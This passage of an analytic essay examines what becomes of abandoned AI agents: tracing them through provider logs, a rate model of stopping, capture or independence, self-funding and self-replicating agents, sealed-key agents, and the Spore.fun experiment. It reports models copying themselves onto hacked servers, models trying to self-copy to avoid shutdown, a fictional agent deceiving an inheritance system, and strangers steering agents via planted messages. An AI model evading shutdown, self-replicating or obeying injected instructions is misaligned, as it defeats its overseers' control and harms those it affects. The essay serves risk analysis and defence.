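A member who received the betting link would see only the agent's email address. The company that provides the model would know which account paid for the agent's requests, but not what the agent did with the replies. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to connect these two pieces of information.

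An investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference number in an email. The investigator notes the time and asks model providers to search their records from around then. If the marker appears, the provider can identify the account and then warn its holder, limit the account or close it.

A malicious operator could remove a reference number by having a program rewrite incoming text before it reaches the model. The researchers therefore use features of meaning that the agent needs to do its job, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Any one feature appears in many conversations, so the investigator secretly picks a combination. There are 142,506 ways to choose five features from a list of 30. If the provider reports any session in which it finds at least four of the five, an operator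 who wants to be certain of escaping has to remove 27 of the 30 from everything the agent reads, which would leave the agent little to work with.

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with exact markers when the operator isn't trying to hide. To show why such markers are needed, they cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible only when its investigation connected with a separate one at OpenAI.

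The method works only if the agent reads the marked text and uses a model on a provider's machines, so it can't trace an agent that runs a model on its operator's own hardware.

For an abandoned agent, the search would lead to the account of someone who has died or a company that has closed. Nobody would be left to warn, but the provider could still stop the agent by suspending the account. For a captured agent, the search would lead to the wrong person, in this case Ines, although the provider's records might also contain the stranger's added instruction, which could lead investigators to the repository. Suspending her account in June would have ended the betting links, but by the autumn it would have stopped only the agent, because the stranger was already sending email from the agent's mailbox without using the agent.

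## Is an abandoned AI agent more likely to run on alone or to be captured?

Strangers captured both Tidewell's agent and Ines Calder's only because of the order of events. If the thief had found Tidewell's key in June instead of August, the prepaid balance would have run out before the domain's buyer set up a mail server, and the agent would have stopped without anyone having directed it.

### Four possible fates

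At first, an abandoned agent runs on alone under its old instructions. It may then stop because its money runs out, its server fails or someone switches it off. A stranger may capture it, or it may become an independent agent with its own money, computing and credentials. How long it runs on alone and what becomes of it depend on which of these happens first, and when.

### Competing rates

Suppose that abandoned agents stop at a rate d, strangers capture them at a rate c, and they become independent at a rate a, all constant and measured per month. On any given day, a running agent's chance of being captured is about c/30 (1 in 600 if c is 0.05), and the chance that any of the three events happens is about (c + d + a)/30. The ratio of these chances is the same every day, so the chance that capture comes first is c/(c + d + a). The share of agents still running unclaimed after t months is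 e^(-(c + d + a)t).

Nobody has measured these rates for AI agents, so the values below are invented. In both cases c is 0.05 and a is 0.01. If nothing else happened, agents running on leftover credit, as Tidewell's did, would stop after about three months on average, and agents whose makers have left a company that still pays the bills would stop after about four years.

| | Leftover credit (d = 0.30) | Company still pays (d = 0.02) |
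|---|---|---|
| Stops first | 83% | 25% |
| Captured first | 14% | 62.5% |
| Independent first | 3% | 12.5% |
| Still running unclaimed after a year | 1.3% | 38% |

Most agents running on leftover credit stop before anyone finds them. Strangers eventually capture most of the agents that a company pays for. After a year, 39% of these have been captured and almost as many are still running alone.

Capture is five times as likely as independence in both columns because c is five times a, and the odds are c/a whatever the stopping rate. A provider that closes unpaid accounts sooner therefore makes both outcomes rarer in the same proportion.

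At these constant rates, about 13 of every 1,000 agents on leftover credit would still be running unclaimed after a year, compared with about 383 of every 1,000 company-paid ones. Anyone who went looking for old abandoned agents would find mostly company-paid ones, which are also the most exposed to capture.

An agent is also less likely to be captured if its domain can't be registered right away. Tidewell closed on 31 January, but nobody could register its domain until 20 June, 140 days later. If capture is impossible for 140 days and the other rates stay the same, only about 24% of agents on leftover credit are still running when it becomes possible, and the chance of capture falls from 14% to about 3%.

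### The case for capture

Strangers can claim valuable names very quickly if they are watching for them. Buyers take almost a tenth of deleted .com names in the second they become available, and an attacker claimed the Python package pingdomv3 almost as soon as its developer deleted it. But only about 20% of expired .com names found a new holder over 300 days, an average rate of about 0.023 a month. If an agent could be reached only through one typical domain, c would be less than half the value in the table. It would be lower still because most buyers only show advertisements, as the investor who bought the tide service's domain did.

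But an agent usually depends on several things that strangers could take over, and their capture rates add together. If its mailbox domain, a downloaded skill, a tool server and its hosting account each had a capture rate of 0.0125, c would be 0.05. Running on alone is harder because the agent needs money, computing and credentials together, while a stranger needs to take over only one of the things it depends on. If the agent had a one-in-five chance of obtaining each, and the chances were unrelated, it would obtain all three less than 1% of the time. The real chances are related, since money buys computing, so the figure would be higher.

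There are also buyers for what an agent has. For example, the group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 resold stolen access to AI models. But a thief who wants cheap access to a model needs only the agent's key, and the agent stops once the thief has spent its balance, so this kind of demand raises d more than c. The agent itself is worth more to someone who wants its mailbox, contacts or permission to enter company systems.

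Once a stranger controls what an agent reads, steering it may take little technical skill, because most agents, unlike the Conficker and Mozi botnets, don't require signed commands. Someone who buys an expired domain could often recognise the agent from its requests, much as So and colleagues worked out the past use of 128 of the 201 expired domains they registered.

### The case against capture

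Many abandoned resources go unclaimed for years. So and colleagues bought 172 heavily used domains at the ordinary price because nobody else had taken them. In Maven Central, half of the namespaces based on a lapsed domain had lost it at least three and a half years earlier. This is good evidence that c is low for many agents. But it doesn't make independence more likely, and if few strangers come looking, most agents will run on alone until they stop.

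A capable agent might also protect itself by renewing its domains and replacing its keys. To renew a domain, it needs access to the registrar account and a way to pay, and the operator's card will probably stop working after the company closes or the person dies. An agent that can pay from its own funds already has part of what it needs to run on its own. Replacing a key shuts out anyone with an old copy, but it doesn't stop a stranger who steers the agent by email.

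If self-protection cut c to 0.01 for the company-paid agents and changed nothing else, half of them would eventually stop, a quarter would be captured by strangers and a quarter would become independent. After a year, 62% would still be running alone. Most well-protected agents with secure funding could therefore run on alone for a long time.

### Can agents pay their own way?

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of independence. At the lowest level, an agent depends on a human sponsor for money and accounts. At the second, it earns enough to cover its costs, but a provider can still stop it by closing its server or account. At the third, it can also set up copies of itself elsewhere, and at the highest, it also revises its own code and methods as conditions change.

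An agent can support itself if its expected income covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a man who reported that his agent wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that its maker says costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the blogging income for other costs. The two figures come from different systems, and the income is one person's unverified claim.

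Freelance work looks harder. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the work. That result dates from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. The paper also points out that most tests measure whether an agent finishes a task but not what the attempt cost.

Qu and colleagues accept that nobody has yet built a fully independent agent, but argue that one could survive by doing a narrow kind of work or earning only some of the time. This is reasonable, especially for an agent that costs little to run. Ines's agent uses 30 cents of model credit a day, so $200 would cover almost two years. But it does very little on that budget, and nobody gave it a way to earn money.

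Competition could also drive earnings down. *on the loose*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that independent agents would bid down the price of online piecework until it barely paid for their computing, and that some would then turn to crime, which can pay better. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent deployed by its maker for a harmless purpose, but rewarded for income, may find that spam or fraud brings in more.

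### Can agents obtain computing and copy themselves?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models separately on each skill they would need to copy themselves across the internet. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were strongest at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the gains in self-copying skills as fast, but AISI saw them only in controlled, simplified tests.

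More recently, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) combined several of these steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told models to break into deliberately weak test servers and set up a working copy of a language model there. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests, and excluded runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Release | Successful runs |
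|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, which was possible because it is an open-weight model: anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights of the Claude and GPT models stay on their makers' machines, so those models installed a copy of another Qwen model instead. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after one prompt.

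Each test server had one simple flaw and no other defences, so the rates would be lower against well-run systems. Stronger models have come out since, so the table probably understates what the best models can now do. The experiment shows that models can copy themselves onto weak machines when a person tells them to, but not whether an abandoned agent would try. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a group of servers. An agent whose credit is running out might be under similar pressure, but few ordinary agents have that access.

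METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the danger of "rogue replication" in 2024, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has since removed self-copying from the abilities that trigger one set of its safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer delays releases because of it.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did not become independent. According to Hyperdimensional, they didn't copy their weights or look for computing power elsewhere. OpenAI still owned the machines they ran on and could have unplugged them.

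*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examined how outsiders could detect AI systems beyond human control and found no confirmed real-world incident involving one. It was published in June, shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion. After 14 expert interviews, the researchers concluded that the most reliable place to detect such an agent is its connection to a model, because a few cloud providers run most of the strongest models. Outsiders can observe much less if the agent runs an open-weight model on its own server.

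Copying can make an agent harder to stop. Qu and colleagues argue that a family of agents persists if it produces new copies faster than people shut them down. Even then, the family can die out by chance. If each copy produces another at a rate s and is shut down at a lower rate k, a family that starts with one copy dies out with probability k/s. When s is twice k, that probability is 50%, but it falls to about 3% once the family has five copies, so early shutdowns matter far more than later ones.

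In the experiments, people told agents to copy themselves or built them to earn money. An ordinary abandoned agent has no such instructions, and Shapira and colleagues found that their agents seldom pursued goals without detailed instructions. Agents like Tidewell's are probably much less likely to run on alone than to be captured, even if capture is also unlikely.

### Does greater ability raise c or a?

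Greater ability probably makes an abandoned agent more likely both to run on alone and to be captured. A more capable agent is likely to hold more money and permissions, so capturing it is worth more effort. It may also be better at spotting crude attempts to steer it, though a copied display name was enough to fool one of Shapira and colleagues' agents.

Greater ability seems to increase the chance of independence more than the chance of capture. Successful runs in Air and colleagues' tests rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and nothing suggests that capture has sped up as much. If greater ability doubled c and multiplied a by ten, the two outcomes in the table would become equally likely. Ability also lowers d if an agent can repair its own faults, which gives strangers more time to capture it and the agent more time to become independent.

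However, an abandoned agent doesn't usually become more able. It keeps using the model its operator chose, unless its settings select newer ones automatically, and it may stop when the provider retires that model. Meanwhile, strangers' tools improve. Silent Push used Claude Opus 5 to write, within hours, a program that could take over thousands of forgotten subdomains. So for an agent abandoned today, c is likely to rise over time while a stays about the same.

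### Agents with sealed keys

Some agents create their wallet keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides a program's memory even from the machine's owner. If a key never leaves that environment, a stranger can't find a copy of it. Other parts of such an agent may run on a blockchain as a smart contract, a program that its author usually can't withdraw.

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses the term "non-overrideability" for the resistance to outside control that an agent gets from its infrastructure. Hu and Fangting point out that such a program can be hard to stop. In 2016, halting one contract, The DAO, required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network.

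One work of design fiction calls an agent "feralized" if it keeps running after its operator dies or loses the keys, or after the members of the group that runs it stop taking part. The work predicts that the agent's behaviour will drift as its model changes and its memory grows, until it does whatever keeps its bills paid. An agent left running alone would then slowly become independent without anyone deciding that it should. The argument is plausible for an agent that already earns money, but it hardly applies to one that answers emails on a prepaid balance.

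Hu and Fangting also imagine strangers capturing ownerless agents for a reward, as the law once let hunters acquire wild animals by catching them. A stranger might put money into a frozen agent, change its keys or win a vote on its future. These methods give very different amounts of control:

| Route | What it gives a stranger |
|---|---|
| The agent's sealed key | Nothing, unless the hardware has a flaw or the designers allowed for recovery |
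| The operator's own key, kept outside the sealed hardware | The operator's authority, if the stranger finds it |
| A vote among the agent's owners | Authority over the agent, if few members still vote |
| Money for its bills | A running agent, but no authority |
| Messages that it reads and remembers | Influence over what it does |

Sealing an agent's credentials therefore removes one route to capture but leaves several others. The seal can also be temporary. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes tee_hee_he, an agent whose sealed credentials had a timed-release recovery window.

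The model also changes for sealed agents on a blockchain, because running out of money only freezes them until someone pays. If a frozen agent restarts with probability p, the effective stopping rate is d(1 - p), and the chance of capture becomes c/(c + a + d(1 - p)). For the agents on leftover credit, a p of 0.9 raises the chance of capture from 14% to 56% and the chance of running on alone from 3% to 11%. This assumes that an agent restarts under its old instructions and that companies still sell it computing power and access to an AI model.

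At the end of Hu and Fangting's fiction, an agent inherits itself. The fictional inheritance standard accepts only human heirs, so the agent hires people to pass identity checks for a false person, whom it registers as its heir. When its real owner dies, the records list this nonexistent person as the lawful owner. Hu and Fangting arrived at this scenario by playing both defenders and attackers with the help of language models. This method is good at finding loopholes but can't show how likely agents are to use them.

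If no one can switch such an agent off, they expect people to isolate it. For instance, companies that issue digital currencies can freeze its money, and websites can stop listing it.

### What happened to Spore.fun's agents

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a study of Spore.fun, an experiment with self-funding AI agents that Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched in December 2024. The agents ran in sealed hardware and held their own wallets and social media accounts. Each issued a cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If it failed to do so within a set time, such as 14 days, the rules required it to destroy itself.

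The first agent's two offspring, Adam and Eve, belonged to the second generation. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. On 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original agent was still alive, and its wallet held about $114,000.

The original agent had shown that a program could raise money and pay for its own computing, although much of the money came from a brief craze for such tokens. CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* later showed its token 99.92% below its peak of 1 January 2025. In late 2026 all the tokens together were worth about $61,600, and a day's trading came to about seven cents. These figures don't show whether the agent still runs or what its wallet holds, but an agent that funds itself by issuing tokens can't earn much from one that hardly anyone buys.

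Strangers exploited the agents without stealing their keys. Automated traders known as snipers watched the public wallets that paid for new tokens and bought up the supply as soon as it appeared, leaving the new agent with too little trade to sustain it. Hu and Rong report that this wiped out "Generation 1", apparently meaning the first attempts to create offspring, since the original agent survived. The developers then rewrote the launch process twice. In the final version, an agent started several tokens at random times, dropped any that attracted suspicious buying and published a token's address only when trade looked normal.

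Strangers repeated an insult until it filled a Spore.fun agent's memory and the agent began using it in its own posts. The sealed hardware protected the agent's keys, but the agent still had to read what strangers wrote. This is a mild form of steering, and nobody appears to have directed a Spore.fun agent for long.

The agents' behaviour also changed without an attacker. Adam and Eve had identical code but diverged within about two weeks. When a developer suggested letting people add features to the next generation, Adam posted that his offspring should have none, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to chance and to the conversations stored in each agent's memory, and reject the idea that either agent had its own intentions. An agent left running alone under its old instructions may therefore behave quite differently after a while.

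The agents depended on people in other ways. X limits automated posting and requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools, so it could stop an agent from posting at any time. A phone company could also reassign the number if nobody kept paying for it. The developers could shut down any agent with a kill switch.

Spore.fun is weak evidence about abandoned agents because its developers were present throughout and repeatedly stepped in, and its own rules killed agents that might otherwise have survived. Still, 13 of its agents were gone within five months, even though they had their own money and sealed keys, which Tidewell's lacked. Most of the pressure on the Spore.fun agents came from hostile traders, a collapsing market and dependence on other companies' services. An abandoned agent would face the same pressures with no one to rewrite its code.

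Programs that use far less computing than AI agents may be able to keep running on their own more easily. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes simple programs that sell digital pictures and use the proceeds to make slightly altered copies of themselves. They have no language model to pay for, but without one they can do little else.

### Is capture safer than independence?

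Judging by who has taken over other abandoned infrastructure, an abandoned agent's most likely captors are gambling advertisers and fraudsters. A security company might take one over only to study it, as watchTowr did with old web shells. A spy would be far more dangerous, particularly if the agent could read a government's or a hospital's files. The spy group Turla waited months and then sent its tools to a single organisation. A similar attack through an agent would be hard to notice among ordinary agents' activity.

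A captured agent is in some ways easier to stop than an independent one. Its captor is a person or group with limited time, whom police can sometimes identify and charge. The agent usually still depends on its old accounts, so one provider can stop it, whereas defenders have to find every copy of an agent that has copied itself. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could freeze an independent agent's funds and hold liable the people who helped to deploy it or profited from it. Freezing the funds might work if a company holds them, but not if they are in a wallet that only the agent controls.

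On the other hand, a captor has a purpose, whereas an independent agent might go on with harmless work. If Ines's agent had somehow learned to pay its bills, the 60 members would probably have kept receiving bird counts. Instead, the stranger who captured it sent them a fraudulent appeal. But an independent agent could also turn to crime to pay for itself, and Hyperdimensional and Qu and colleagues both expect some agents to do so.

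For most agents abandoned today, capture is probably worse, because they have little ability of their own and a captor adds a plan and a motive. One person could also capture many agents at once, as Moltbook's exposed database would have allowed. For a much more capable agent, running on alone is probably worse, because an agent that copies itself can become impossible to bring back under control, while a captor may lose interest or get arrested.

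Hyperdimensional opposes a complete ban on independent agents. It argues that agents shut out of lawful work would turn to crime, and proposes permanent identifiers so that companies can refuse to deal with agents that break the law. Abandoned agents would make this system harder to run, because their identifiers would still point to operators who had died or closed down, and anyone who captured an agent could use its identifier.

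A captured agent can also end up running on its own. Hyperdimensional's writer has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release self-supporting agents as performance art or because they believe software can't be dangerous. Someone like that could capture an abandoned agent, give it money, a server and an open-weight model, and leave it to run. It would again have no operator, but it would start with the captor's instructions and the former owner's contacts.
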